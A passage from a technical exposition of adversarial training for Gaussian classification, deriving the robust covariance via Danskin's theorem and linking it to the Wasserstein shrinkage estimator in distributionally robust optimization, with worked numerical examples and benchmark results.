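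$$\tfrac12 (1+m_i)^2\,\frac{a_i + (\mu_i^* - \mu_i)^2}{s_i} + \tfrac12\log s_i .$$

This is not a convex function of the variance. With no adversary and the right mean, for instance, it curves downwards wherever $s_i$ is more than twice $a_i$. That is inconvenient, because only for a convex function does a zero derivative guarantee a global minimum. Ilyas and colleagues therefore change the parameters to $T = \Sigma^{-1}$ and $h = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. (They write $m$ for the second one, which invites confusion with the entries of $M$.) With $t_i = 1/s_i$ and $h_i = \mu_i/s_i$, the same loss becomes

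$$\tfrac12(1+m_i)^2\left[t_i\left(a_i + \mu_i^{*2}\right) - 2h_i\mu_i^* + \frac{h_i^2}{t_i}\right] - \tfrac12\log t_i .$$

The first two terms in the bracket are linear in $t_i$ and $h_i$. The third, a square divided by a positive number, is convex, and so is $-\log t_i$. The whole loss is therefore convex for any fixed $M$, which is Lemma 3 of Ilyas and colleagues. They prove it differently, by showing that the matrix of second derivatives is a covariance matrix and so has no negative eigenvalues. (Their printed likelihood contains an integral that diverges, because the exponent has the wrong sign. The gradient they take from it is right.)

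The derivatives with respect to $h_i$ and $t_i$ are zero when

$$(1+m_i)^2(\mu_i - \mu_i^*) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1+m_i)^2\left(a_i + \mu_i^{*2} - \mu_i^2\right) = s_i .$$

The first equation gives $\mu = \mu^*$, so the learner still finds the true mean. With that mean, the second becomes $s_i = (1+m_i)^2 a_i$, or in matrix form

$$\Sigma = (I+M)^2\,\Sigma^* .$$

This result is expected because the map multiplies every deviation along axis $i$ by $1+m_i$, so the standard deviation grows by the same factor, and the learner fits the stretched distribution. The two equations are not quite independent, because the terms $\mu_i^{*2} - \mu_i^2$ in the second cancel only after the first has determined the mean. Ilyas and colleagues call the equations completely independent and leave these terms out from the start, which does not change the answer.

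### Danskin's theorem

The real adversary does not commit to a matrix. When the learner changes $\Sigma$, the best $M$ changes too, so the learner needs the derivative of the loss after the reply:

$$f(\theta) = \max_{z \in Z} \phi(\theta, z) .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $z$ for the adversary's choice from a set $Z$. It looks as if one has to work out how the best $z$ moves with $\theta$. Danskin's theorem, from a 1967 monograph on max-min problems and weapons allocation, makes this unnecessary. If $Z$ is a fixed, closed and bounded set and a single $z^*$ is best at $\theta$, then

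$$\nabla f(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\,\phi(\theta, z^*) .$$

One can compute the gradient of $f(\theta) = \max_{z \in Z} \phi(\theta, z)$ by finding the adversary's best reply $z$, holding it fixed, and differentiating $\phi$ with respect to $\theta$. For example, let $\phi(\theta, z) = z\theta - z^2/2$, with $z$ between −10 and 10. When $\theta$ is also in this range, the best $z$ is $\theta$, so $f(\theta) = \theta^2/2$, which has slope $\theta$. Differentiating $\phi$ with $z$ fixed gives $z$, which also equals $\theta$ at the best reply. This works because $\phi$ has zero slope in $z$ at its maximum, so a small shift in the best $z$ changes the value only to second order. If the maximum lies on the boundary of $Z$, the same holds for shifts along the boundary, provided that the boundary does not move as $\theta$ changes.

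When several replies are equally good, $f$ can have a kink. For example, let $\phi(\theta,z) = z\theta$ with $z$ between −1 and 1, so that $f(\theta) = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $z$ is a best reply. Choosing $z = 1$ there gives a derivative of 1, so a descent step moves left and raises $f$. For a convex loss, the theorem then gives a set of slopes, which are the averages of the slopes produced by the different best replies. A minimum is a point where this set contains zero.

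Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify adversarial training. They state that the negative gradient at any one maximiser, if it is not zero, is a descent direction for the worst-case loss. This can fail when several maximisers tie, as the example of $|\theta|$ shows. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that a training step that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to others, and so raise the worst-case loss. Danskin's Descent Direction, a remedy from 2023, uses several adversarial examples to approximate the direction of steepest descent.

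Neural network training also violates a more basic condition of Danskin's theorem, which requires the worst perturbation to be found exactly. Training uses whatever perturbation the search finds. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply to adversarial training, although the method works well in practice against the perturbations it trains on. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at a suboptimal perturbation is zero, so training stops at a point that is not a minimum.

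The Gaussian problem avoids both difficulties because the best map is unique and has an explicit formula. Ties can return if the features are correlated and the adversary may only rescale them. In the earlier example with correlation 0.9 and a budget of 0.08, two maps did equally well, and they give the learner different gradients.

### The robust covariance

The learner's equation is $s = (1+m)^2 a$ along each axis, and the adversary's is $m = 1/(\lambda s - 1)$. The second gives $1 + m = \lambda s/(\lambda s - 1)$, and putting this into the first gives

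$$(\lambda s - 1)^2 = \lambda^2 a s .$$

At the adversary's maximum $\lambda s$ is greater than 1, so the square root is $\lambda s - 1 = \lambda\sqrt{as}$. Dividing by $\lambda$ leaves a quadratic equation in the robust standard deviation, $s - \sqrt a\,\sqrt s - 1/\lambda = 0$, whose positive solution is

$$\sqrt s = \frac{\sqrt a + \sqrt{a + 4/\lambda}}{2} .$$

Squaring this and writing the result for all axes together gives the robust covariance of Lemma 4 and Theorem 2:

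$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma^* + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma^* + \tfrac14\Sigma^{*2}} .$$

Ilyas and colleagues derive it with the quadratic formula, taking the plus sign before the root without explaining the choice. The minus sign corresponds to $\lambda s < 1$, which the sign-change argument in the previous section rules out.

### The budget moves with the mean

Danskin's theorem needs a fixed set $Z$, but the set of matrices that Ilyas and colleagues allow is not fixed. They measure the budget by $\mathbb{E}\|Mv\|_2^2$, where $v$ is the deviation from the model's mean. If that mean is wrong, the budget condition is

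$$\sum_i m_i^2\left[a_i + (\mu_i^* - \mu_i)^2\right] = \varepsilon^2 .$$

A learner that misplaces the mean makes all deviations larger, which forces the adversary to use smaller scalings. Ilyas and colleagues check that the set is closed and bounded, which is true for every $\mu$, but they don't check that it is the same set for every $\mu$.

This can matter a great deal in other problems. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) gives a small example. The learner picks $x$ and the adversary picks $y$, both between −1 and 1, subject to $x + y \le 0$. The loss is $x^2 + y + 1$. The adversary's best reply is $y = -x$, which makes the loss $x^2 - x + 1$, lowest at $x = 1/2$. A learner that holds $y$ fixed when differentiating gets $2x$ instead of $2x - 1$. The missing $-1$ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier times the derivative of $-x$, the upper limit on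 $y$. With a step size of 1, this learner jumps back and forth between $x$ and $-x$. With small steps it settles at $x = 0$, where the loss after the adversary's reply is 1 instead of the best possible 3/4.

In the Gaussian problem, holding $M$ fixed gives a derivative of $(I+M)^2(\mu - \mu^*)$ with respect to $h$, and including the extra term reduces this to $(I+M)(\mu - \mu^*)$. Near the true mean of the running example, the uncorrected derivative against the standard model is 88% too large in the second feature. Both versions are zero only at $\mu = \mu^*$, so the error does not change the solution, but it invalidates the proof because a maximum of convex functions is guaranteed to be convex only if it is taken over a fixed set. Without convexity, a zero derivative does not establish a global minimum.

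A direct argument avoids the difficulty. Let $M_r$ be the best map against the robust model $(\mu^*, \Sigma_r)$, and let $\delta_r(x) = M_r(x - \mu^*)$ be the perturbation it produces. Two facts hold at once:

- The perturbed data have mean $\mu^*$ and covariance $(I+M_r)^2\Sigma^* = \Sigma_r$. The robust model is therefore the maximum-likelihood fit to them, and any other model has a higher mean loss on the same perturbed data.
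- Against the robust model, no perturbation within the average budget does more damage than $\delta_r$.

Now write $W$ for a model's mean loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. For any other model $(\mu, \Sigma)$,

$$W(\mu,\Sigma) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell(x + \delta_r(x); \mu, \Sigma) \;>\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell(x + \delta_r(x); \mu^*, \Sigma_r) \;=\; W(\mu^*, \Sigma_r) .$$

So the robust model is the unique best choice. The first inequality holds even when the other model has the wrong mean, although $\delta_r$ is then not a matrix times that model's own deviations. The linear-map adversary does as well as one that can use any function, so its best map does at least as much damage as $\delta_r$.

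A pair like this is a saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone, so it does not matter who moves first. The argument does not require a small budget, whereas Theorem 2 covers only budgets below some threshold. The data also need not be normal. Any distribution with mean $\mu^*$ and covariance $\Sigma^*$ leads to the same robust model, because the best-fitting Gaussian always matches the mean and covariance of the data.

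The worst-case loss becomes convex if we again view the adversary as choosing a function from inputs to perturbations, with a limit on the perturbations' mean squared length. That limit does not depend on the model, so the set of allowed functions is fixed. For each function, the loss is convex in $T$ and $h$, so the maximum over the allowed functions is convex too.

### An equation for the multiplier

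The formula for $\Sigma_r$ contains $\lambda$, which depends on the budget and on $\Sigma_r$ itself. Ilyas and colleagues leave it implicit and prove upper and lower bounds, but a short calculation determines it exactly. The adversary spends $a_i m_i^2 = a_i/(\lambda s_i - 1)^2$ on axis $i$. At the robust model the denominator equals $\lambda^2 a_i s_i$, so the true variance cancels and the spending is $1/(\lambda^2 s_i)$. Adding up the axes gives

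$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_r^{-1}\right) = \lambda^2\varepsilon^2 .$$

The root-mean-square displacement along an axis is then $1/(\lambda\sqrt{s_i})$, inversely proportional to the robust standard deviation. It is also the amount by which the standard deviation grows, $\sqrt{s_i} - \sqrt{a_i}$. With the formula for $\sqrt{s_i}$, the budget becomes an equation in which $\lambda$ is the only unknown:

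$$\frac14\sum_i\left(\sqrt{a_i + 4/\lambda} - \sqrt{a_i}\right)^2 = \varepsilon^2 .$$

The left side falls steadily from infinity to zero as $\lambda$ rises, so every budget has exactly one solution.

Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, had already solved an equivalent problem in statistics. Their equation for the multiplier is the one above, multiplied by $\lambda$ and rearranged, and their proof contains the trace identity. They also give lower and upper bounds on $\lambda$. For the running example these are 0.0036 and 0.0469, and halving the interval 20 times finds $\lambda$ to seven decimal places. When $\lambda a_i$ is very large, subtracting two nearly equal square roots loses precision. Computing $\sqrt{s_i}$ is then safer because it only involves sums of positive numbers, and the budget can be checked with $\sum_i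 1/(\lambda^2 s_i)$.

In the running example, with variances 256 and 25 and a budget of 20, the solution is $\lambda = 1/36$, so $4/\lambda = 144$. The robust standard deviations are $(16 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 18$ and $(5 + \sqrt{169})/2 = 9$.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation | 16 | 5 |
| Adversary's scaling $m_i$ | 1/8 | 4/5 |
| Root-mean-square displacement | 2 | 4 |
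| Robust standard deviation | 18 | 9 |
| Budget used | 4 | 16 |

In each column, the displacement times the robust standard deviation is 36, which is $1/\lambda$. Against the standard model, the adversary used 19.4 of its 20 units on the second feature. The robust model assigns that feature so much variance that the adversary now uses 4 units on the first. The condition number falls from $256/25 = 10.24$ to $324/81 = 4$. It falls for every cloud that is not already round, because $1 + m_i$ is larger along the thinner axes.

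For the running example, the bounds of Ilyas and colleagues place $\lambda$ between 0.0086 and 0.243, a 28-fold range. From Appendix E.3.6 of their paper onwards, $\varepsilon$ stands for the squared budget, which the definition of the problem writes as $\varepsilon^2$, and the bounds in Theorem 2 use the same notation. A reader who took $\varepsilon$ in the theorem to be a norm would conclude that $\lambda$ grows like $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ as the budget shrinks, when it actually grows like $1/\varepsilon$. In the running example, setting the sum to $\varepsilon = 4.47$ instead of $\varepsilon^2 = 20$ would give robust standard deviations of 16.8 and 7.0.

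For the other example, with variances 1 and 0.01 and a budget of 0.04, the equation gives $\lambda \approx 17.7$ and robust standard deviations of 1.05 and 0.29. The condition number drops from 100 to 13.

### Small budgets, large budgets and random noise

When the variance $a_i$ along an axis is much larger than $4/\lambda$, the formula gives a robust variance of about $a_i + 2/\lambda$. When $a_i$ is much smaller than $4/\lambda$, the robust variance is close to $1/\lambda$. It never falls below $1/\lambda$, however thin the cloud is along that axis.

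For a small budget, $\lambda$ is large and every axis is in the first case. All variances then grow by nearly the same amount,

$$\frac2\lambda \approx \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{*-1})}} .$$

This is proportional to $\varepsilon$, not to its square. Random noise is much weaker. Adding independent noise of equal strength in every direction to the training data, with the same average budget, increases each variance by only $\varepsilon^2/d$. As in the attack on the standard model, noise lacks the term proportional to the displacement. With a root-mean-square displacement of $r$, the best map turns a variance of $a$ into $a + 2r\sqrt a + r^2$, while noise turns it into $a + r^2$. In the second feature of the running example, where $a = 25$ and $r = 4$, the map gives $25 + 40 + 16 = 81$ and noise gives $25 + 16 = 41$.

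| Average budget $\varepsilon^2$ | Robust variances | Condition number | Variances after training with noise | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 256.97 and 25.96 | 9.90 | 256.005 and 25.005 | 10.24 |
| 20 | 324 and 81 | 4.00 | 266 and 35 | 7.60 |
| 2,000 | 2,041 and 1,513 | 1.35 | 1,256 and 1,025 | 1.23 |

At a budget of 0.01, the adversary adds almost 200 times as much variance as the noise does. When the budget is 20, noise training would need more than five times that, 104, to bring the condition number down to 4.

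As the budget grows without limit, the robust covariance approaches $(\varepsilon^2/d)\,I$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that its condition number decreases to 1 and that the order of its eigenvalues never changes. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the same trend in two dimensions, where the learned covariance blends with the identity matrix while the learned mean stays the same.

The variances approach this limit slowly, though. At a budget of 2,000, which is seven times the total variance of the clean data, the limiting formula gives 1,000 for both variances, but the true values are 2,041 and 1,513. The gap between the two standard deviations is 11 in the clean data and 9 at a budget of 20. In general, the gap always stays above half its original size, which is 5.5 here, so the cloud becomes rounder only because both standard deviations grow. Noise training has no such lower limit on the gap.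 In this example, it gives a rounder covariance than training against the best map once the budget exceeds roughly 770, although both variances are still smaller with noise.

### The training loop

With two features one can solve for the robust model directly, so training is not really necessary. But adversarial training in general alternates between an attack and an update, and Ilyas and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to claim that this procedure arrives at exactly the robust parameters. In the Gaussian problem, in the coordinates of the cloud's axes, it looks like this:

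1. Compute the mean squared deviation $S_{ii}$ of the data from the model's current mean along each axis.
2. Find the $\lambda$ above $1/\min_i s_i$ for which $\sum_i S_{ii}/(\lambda s_i - 1)^2 = \varepsilon^2$, and set $m_i = 1/(\lambda s_i - 1)$.
3. Move every input $x$ to $\tilde x = x + Mv$.
4. Keep the moved inputs fixed and take one gradient step in $T$ and $h$ to lower their mean loss.
5. Return to the first step, and stop when $M$ no longer changes.

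In the fourth step, the gradient with respect to $h$ is $\mu - \mathbb{E}[\tilde x]$, and the gradient with respect to $T$ is half of $\mathbb{E}[\tilde x\tilde x^\top] - \mu\mu^\top - \Sigma$. The step therefore moves the model's mean and covariance towards those of the perturbed data.

Training with the moved inputs held fixed, rather than the matrix $M$, also keeps the perturbations within the budget. Their displacements then don't change as the model changes, whereas with $M$ fixed they change with the mean and may exceed the budget. Holding the moved inputs fixed also gives the correct gradient with respect to $h$, which is $(I+M)(\mu - \mu^*)$.

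Refitting the model completely to the perturbed data each round, instead of taking gradient steps, works in the running example. The standard model's standard deviations of 16 and 5 become 16.8 and 9.4, then 18.5 and 8.7, then 17.8 and 9.1, then 18.1 and 9.0. They overshoot in alternate directions, and each overshoot is a little less than half the size of the last.

Training against the best map does not work in general. For example, with two features of variance 1 and a budget of 2, the robust model has a standard deviation of 2 for each feature, with $m_1 = m_2 = 1$. If the fit starts out slightly uneven, the adversary stretches the feature with the smaller model variance more, the refit overcorrects, and the adversary switches to the other feature. For two features of equal variance, each complete refit multiplies a small imbalance by about $-2m$, so the imbalance grows whenever the map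 stretches deviations by more than half. In this example, the imbalance doubles at first, and training ends in a permanent cycle in which the model's standard deviations are about 1.16 and 2.41 and swap places every round.

Shorter steps prevent this. If each variance moves only halfway to its refitted value, the imbalance halves each round instead of doubling, and both variances settle at 2. This halfway move is approximately a rescaled gradient step. More generally, the worst-case loss is convex in $T$ and $h$ and has a single minimum, so gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the robust model from any starting point.

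## The same problem stated as a worst-case distribution

The matrix $M$ moves every input, so it changes the data distribution. The learner's mean loss depends only on the new distribution, not on which input went where. We can therefore let the adversary choose the distribution directly and limit how far it may be from the original. This is a distributionally robust optimization (DRO) problem, and the solution by Nguyen and colleagues comes from that field.

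Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe DRO as a blend of two older approaches. Stochastic programming minimises the average loss under a single known distribution. Robust optimization ignores probabilities and minimises the loss at the worst value in a set. DRO minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in a set $\mathcal{P}$, the ambiguity set:

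$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x)\big] .$$

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, and some of them are implausible. Later work therefore often uses all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, typically the observed data.

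### The cost of moving a distribution

The type-2 Wasserstein distance measures how much one has to move a distribution to turn it into another. Imagine the two distributions as piles of earth. A transport plan assigns a destination to each bit of earth in the first pile so that together they form the second. Its cost is the mean squared distance travelled, and the Wasserstein distance is the square root of the lowest possible cost:

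$$W_2(P, Q)^2 = \inf \; \mathbb{E}\,\|x - x'\|_2^2 ,$$

where the infimum is over all joint distributions of $x$ and $x'$ in which $x$ follows $P$ and $x'$ follows $Q$.

A perturbation within the average budget is a transport plan with mean squared displacement at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the perturbed distribution lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean one. Conversely, an adversary can produce any distribution within that distance by following the optimal plan, although this may require sending identical inputs to different places at random. The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the clean distribution therefore contains exactly the distributions this adversary can produce. The per-input attack can be described the same way, but with a type-$\infty$ distance, because it limits the largest displacement instead of the mean squared one.

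A map can use the whole budget and still leave the distribution inside the ball, short of its edge. For example, reflecting every input from a Gaussian across the mean moves nearly all of them but leaves the distribution unchanged. The unwanted map with $\lambda = 49.7$ was close to such a reflection, and moved the distribution by only 0.02 with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

The best map has no such waste. For two normal distributions with the same mean and the same axes, the distance has a simple formula:

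$$W_2^2 = \sum_i \left(\sqrt{s_i} - \sqrt{a_i}\right)^2 ,$$

where $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the variances along axis $i$. The best map multiplies each standard deviation by $1 + m_i$, which is positive, so each term equals $m_i^2 a_i$ and the sum is the whole budget. Against the robust model of the running example, it is $(18-16)^2 + (9-5)^2 = 20$.

The data need not be normal for this. For any two distributions with means $\mu, \mu'$ and covariances $\Sigma, \Sigma'$, the Wasserstein distance is at least the Gelbrich distance,

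$$\sqrt{\|\mu - \mu'\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left[\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2\left(\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma'\Sigma^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right]} ,$$

which depends only on the means and covariances. For the clean data and the data after the best map, the Gelbrich distance is $\varepsilon$. The map itself is a transport plan with cost $\varepsilon^2$, so the Wasserstein distance cannot be larger than $\varepsilon$ either. The best map therefore reaches the edge of the ball whatever the shape of the data.

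### Estimating a covariance from few samples

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to estimate the precision matrix, not to study attacks. This matrix is the inverse of the covariance, and it appears in the optimal rules for classification and for choosing investments. The sample covariance has no inverse when there are fewer samples than features. It also has none for two data points at $(16, 0)$ and $(-16, 0)$, which have a sample variance of 256 in the first feature and 0 in the second. Maximum likelihood then fails because the likelihood grows without limit as the model's second variance approaches zero. Even with enough samples, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance tends to be too high and the smallest too low.

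Their remedy is to prepare for every normal distribution near the one that the sample suggests. With $X$ for the precision matrix, they solve

$$\min_{\mu, X} \left\{ -\log\det X + \max_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[(x-\mu)^\top X (x-\mu)\big] \right\} ,$$

where $Q$ can be any normal distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the one with the sample's mean and covariance. Since $-\log\det X = \log\det\Sigma$, this objective is twice the mean loss of the Gaussian classification problem, apart from a constant. The radius $\rho$ takes the place of $\varepsilon$, and the sample covariance takes the place of the true one.

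This ambiguity set is not convex, because a mixture of two normal distributions is generally not normal. Nonconvex problems are often intractable, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that this one is equivalent to a convex problem. When they also let the adversary shift the mean, the learner's best response is still to use the sample mean, and the best $X$ is the same as if the mean were known.

Their solution keeps the eigenvectors of the sample covariance and changes only the eigenvalues. In the notation used here, with $\lambda$ for their multiplier, an eigenvalue $a$ of the sample covariance becomes the precision eigenvalue

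$$x = \lambda\left[1 - \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{a^2\lambda^2 + 4a\lambda} - a\lambda\right)\right] .$$

This is the inverse of the robust variance. At the robust model, the variance $s$ along each axis satisfies $(\lambda s - 1)^2 = \lambda^2 a s$. Substituting $s = 1/x$ and multiplying by $x^2$ gives

$$(\lambda - x)^2 = \lambda^2 a x, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x^2 - (2\lambda + a\lambda^2)\,x + \lambda^2 = 0 .$$

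The quadratic formula then gives their expression. The sign before the root is minus because $\lambda s > 1$ means $x < \lambda$. For the second feature of the running example, with $a = 25$ and $\lambda = 1/36$, the bracket equals $4/9$, so $x = 1/81$ and the variance is 81, as before.

Their equation for the multiplier follows from the earlier budget equation by expanding the squares and multiplying by $\lambda$:

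$$\left(\varepsilon^2 - \tfrac12\sum_i a_i\right)\lambda - d + \tfrac12\sum_i\sqrt{a_i^2\lambda^2 + 4a_i\lambda} = 0 ,$$

with $\rho = \varepsilon$. In the running example the three terms are $-3.347$, $-2$ and $5.347$.

They also derive the worst distribution for any given $X$. It is normal, with covariance

$$\lambda^2(\lambda I - X)^{-1}\,\hat\Sigma\,(\lambda I - X)^{-1} ,$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the sample covariance. This is the covariance of the sample after the best linear map, since $\lambda(\lambda I - X)^{-1}$ is again $I + M$. At the optimal $X$, it equals $X^{-1}$, which is the saddle point found earlier.

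The two adversaries differ when a sample variance is exactly zero. For the two data points above and $\rho^2 = 20$, the estimator assigns variances of 292 and 18.8, so the distributional adversary has spread the data along an axis where the sample does not vary. A diagonal map cannot do this, since any multiple of a zero deviation is zero. A learner facing only diagonal maps could still shrink its estimate of the second variance towards zero and lower its loss without limit. If the sample variance is positive, however small, the difference disappears, because the map can scale the deviations by a large enough factor.

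Nguyen and colleagues call the result the Wasserstein shrinkage estimator because it shrinks the eigenvalues of the precision matrix. Rotating the data rotates the estimate in the same way. They point out that this property, the preserved order of the eigenvalues and the falling condition number all follow from the problem without being imposed. The statistician Charles Stein had earlier proposed a different shrinkage of the sample eigenvalues. It could change their order and, with few samples, make some negative, so it needed a separate correction.

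The estimator cannot correct errors in the sample's eigenvectors. It also raises every variance, including the largest, which the sample already tends to overestimate. The classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu)$ does not change when all variances grow by the same factor, so only the ratios between variances affect it.

### Sampling error and attacks

In the statistical problem, the ball is centered on the sample, and the learner hopes it contains the true distribution. More data bring the sample closer to the true distribution, so the radius can shrink. Nguyen and colleagues note that, for large $n$, a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence, where $n$ is the number of samples. In the problem Ilyas and colleagues study, the ball is centered on the true distribution and contains the attacked data. Its radius depends on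 the attacker's strength, so more training data do not shrink it.

A learner with limited data may have to handle both sampling error and an attack. If the true distribution is within $\rho$ of the sample and the attack moves it by at most $\varepsilon$, the triangle inequality puts the attacked distribution within $\rho + \varepsilon$ of the sample. Training with this larger radius therefore protects against both, but it may be too cautious, since sampling error and the attack may not shift the distribution in the same direction.

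### Tests on synthetic and real data

Nguyen and colleagues compared their estimator with two established ones, linear shrinkage and the $\ell_1$-regularised estimator. Linear shrinkage mixes the sample covariance with a diagonal matrix of the sample variances. The $\ell_1$-regularised estimator penalises the absolute values of the precision matrix's entries, which sets many of them to zero. None of the tests included an attacker, so they measure only protection against sampling error.

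The synthetic data had 20 features and a known covariance. In each of 100 trials, they drew between 10 and 60 samples and measured the error with Stein's loss,

$$-\log\det(X\Sigma_0) + \mathrm{tr}(X\Sigma_0) - d ,$$

where $\Sigma_0$ is the true covariance. This loss is zero only when $X$ is the true precision matrix. With the best setting for each method, the Wasserstein estimator had a lower loss than linear shrinkage in every configuration, and a somewhat lower one than the $\ell_1$ method. Its lead was largest for small samples. However, finding these best settings required knowing the true covariance, which nobody has in practice.

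The best radius shrank roughly as $n^{-0.61}$ to $n^{-0.68}$, depending on the share of nonzero entries in the random matrix used to generate the true covariance. This is faster than the $n^{-1/2}$ rate from the confidence argument. The difference suggests that, for large samples, a ball large enough to reliably contain the true distribution is larger than the best one.

A test on gene expression data is closest to the Gaussian classification problem, because it uses the same kind of linear classifier. One dataset separates tumour tissue from normal tissue in colon cancer, with 29 profiles for training and 33 for testing. The other separates two types of leukemia, with 38 and 34. Nguyen and colleagues used only the first 20 to 100 features of each profile and chose the settings by cross-validation on the training data. Converted from their percentages, the numbers of correctly classified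 test profiles are:

| Features | Colon (of 33): Wasserstein | Colon: $\ell_1$ | Leukemia (of 34): Wasserstein | Leukemia: $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 40 | 25 | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| 80 | 26 | 26 | 31 | 28 |
| 100 | 25 | 24 | 31 | 28 |

Always guessing the more common class would get 20 right in each dataset. The Wasserstein estimator did better in five of the eight comparisons and worse in one, and the difference was never more than three profiles. The test sets are small, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

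The results for investment were mixed. The task was to find the portfolio with the lowest variance, using monthly returns from 1996 to 2016, with the first ten years for tuning and the rest for testing. The Wasserstein estimator's portfolios had higher standard deviations than those of the $\ell_1$ method, both with 48 industry portfolios to choose from (3.146 against 3.077) and with 100 portfolios (3.518 against 3.423). They also had the highest ratio of return to risk in both cases (0.223 against 0.217, and 0.307 against 0.295), but only because their average returns were higher, which the method does not aim for.

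The last test used daily sunlight over a grid of 400 map cells in the Swiss Alps. Each estimate came from a single year, so there were fewer days than cells, and was compared with the covariance of the other twelve years. A version of the Wasserstein estimator that assumes distant cells are conditionally independent had an average loss 13.5% lower than the $\ell_1$ method's. This version had an advantage because it used information about the map that the $\ell_1$ method did not have. The version without this information has the explicit formula above and took 0.08 seconds to compute, while the $\ell_1$ method took about 25 minutes.

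### Where the equivalence ends

The expected value of a quadratic loss depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, so all distributions that share these produce the same expected loss. This is why the linear map and the worst-case distribution are equally harmful.

This suggests an even stronger adversary, who may choose any distribution whose mean and covariance are within a Gelbrich distance $\varepsilon$ of the originals. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* calls this set the Gelbrich hull. It contains the Wasserstein ball and is usually larger. For example, a standard normal distribution and a coin flip between $-1$ and $1$ have the same mean and variance, so the Gelbrich distance between them is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.64.

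For quadratic losses, the larger set gives the adversary no advantage if the data are elliptical, meaning that their density depends only on the Mahalanobis distance from the mean, as it does for normal distributions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves this and shows that an elliptical distribution of the same family attains the worst case. This result also justifies Nguyen and colleagues' decision to consider only normal distributions, since no other distribution in the ball is worse than the worst normal one. In the Gaussian problem, the data need not even be elliptical if the covariance is invertible, because the best map works for data of any shape.

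Linear regression is another case in which a linear adversary is as strong as any other. Suppose a model predicts $y$ by $w^\top x$, with a root-mean-square error of $R$, and the adversary may change $x$ but not $y$. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives the worst mean squared error over the Wasserstein ball as $(R + \varepsilon\|w\|_2)^2$ when the distance is Euclidean. A linear attack achieves it. With $r = w^\top x - y$ for the error on one example, the adversary adds

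$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{R}\, r\, \frac{w}{\|w\|_2}$$

to the input. This has mean squared length $\varepsilon^2$ and multiplies every error by $1 + \varepsilon\|w\|_2/R$. Here $\delta$ is a linear function of $x$ and $y$ together, because the error itself is.

With other losses, the shape of the distribution matters, and a linear map can fall short, as it did earlier for an adversary who wanted to cause wrong labels. For another example, take data from a standard normal distribution, a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the loss $\max(0, x - 1)$, which is zero up to 1 and then rises in a straight line. The mean loss depends on what the adversary may do:

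| Adversary | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.083 |
| Best scaling of all deviations | 0.227 |
| Best scaling plus a fixed shift | 0.278 |
| Any perturbation (the Wasserstein ball) | 0.322 |
| Any distribution in the Gelbrich hull | 0.434 |

The best perturbation leaves all inputs below 0.54 unchanged and moves the other 29% up by 0.92. A linear map cannot reproduce this, because it also uses part of the perturbation budget to push inputs below the mean farther down, where the loss is zero.

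The Gelbrich hull overstates the possible damage by about a third because its worst distribution, which has only two values, can't be reached from normal data within the budget. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that for losses made of several quadratic pieces, the worst case over the hull is easy to compute but may be only a loose upper bound on the worst case over the ball.

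The choice of distance can change the attack just as much. Suppose the budget limits the mean distance moved instead of the mean squared distance, and the adversary cannot change labels. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that robust training is the same as ordinary training with a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times a norm of the weights. The adversary approaches the worst-case loss by moving a smaller and smaller share of the data farther and farther. No distribution attains it, because the slope of the logistic loss approaches its maximum but never reaches it.

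## What robustness the training buys, and what it costs

In the running example, the standard model has a mean loss of 5.38 on clean data and 6.70 under the best linear map, leaving out the constant $\frac d2\log 2\pi$. The robust model's losses are 5.64 and 6.09. Training against the map lowers the attacked loss by 0.61 and raises the clean loss by about 0.25. The robust model has the lower mean loss overall if attacks are present more than 29% of the time.

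These figures assume that the attacker knows which model it faces. It hardly needs to:

| Model | Clean data | Map aimed at the standard model | Map aimed at the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.38 | 6.70 | 6.63 |
| Robust | 5.64 | 6.07 | 6.09 |

A map computed for a different model still does about 95% as much damage as one computed for the model under attack, because both maps mostly stretch the thin second feature. Attacks on neural networks also transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images they had perturbed and relabelled using a ResNet-50, a common image network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the ResNet-50. They conclude that attacks transfer because different models learn similar non-robust features.

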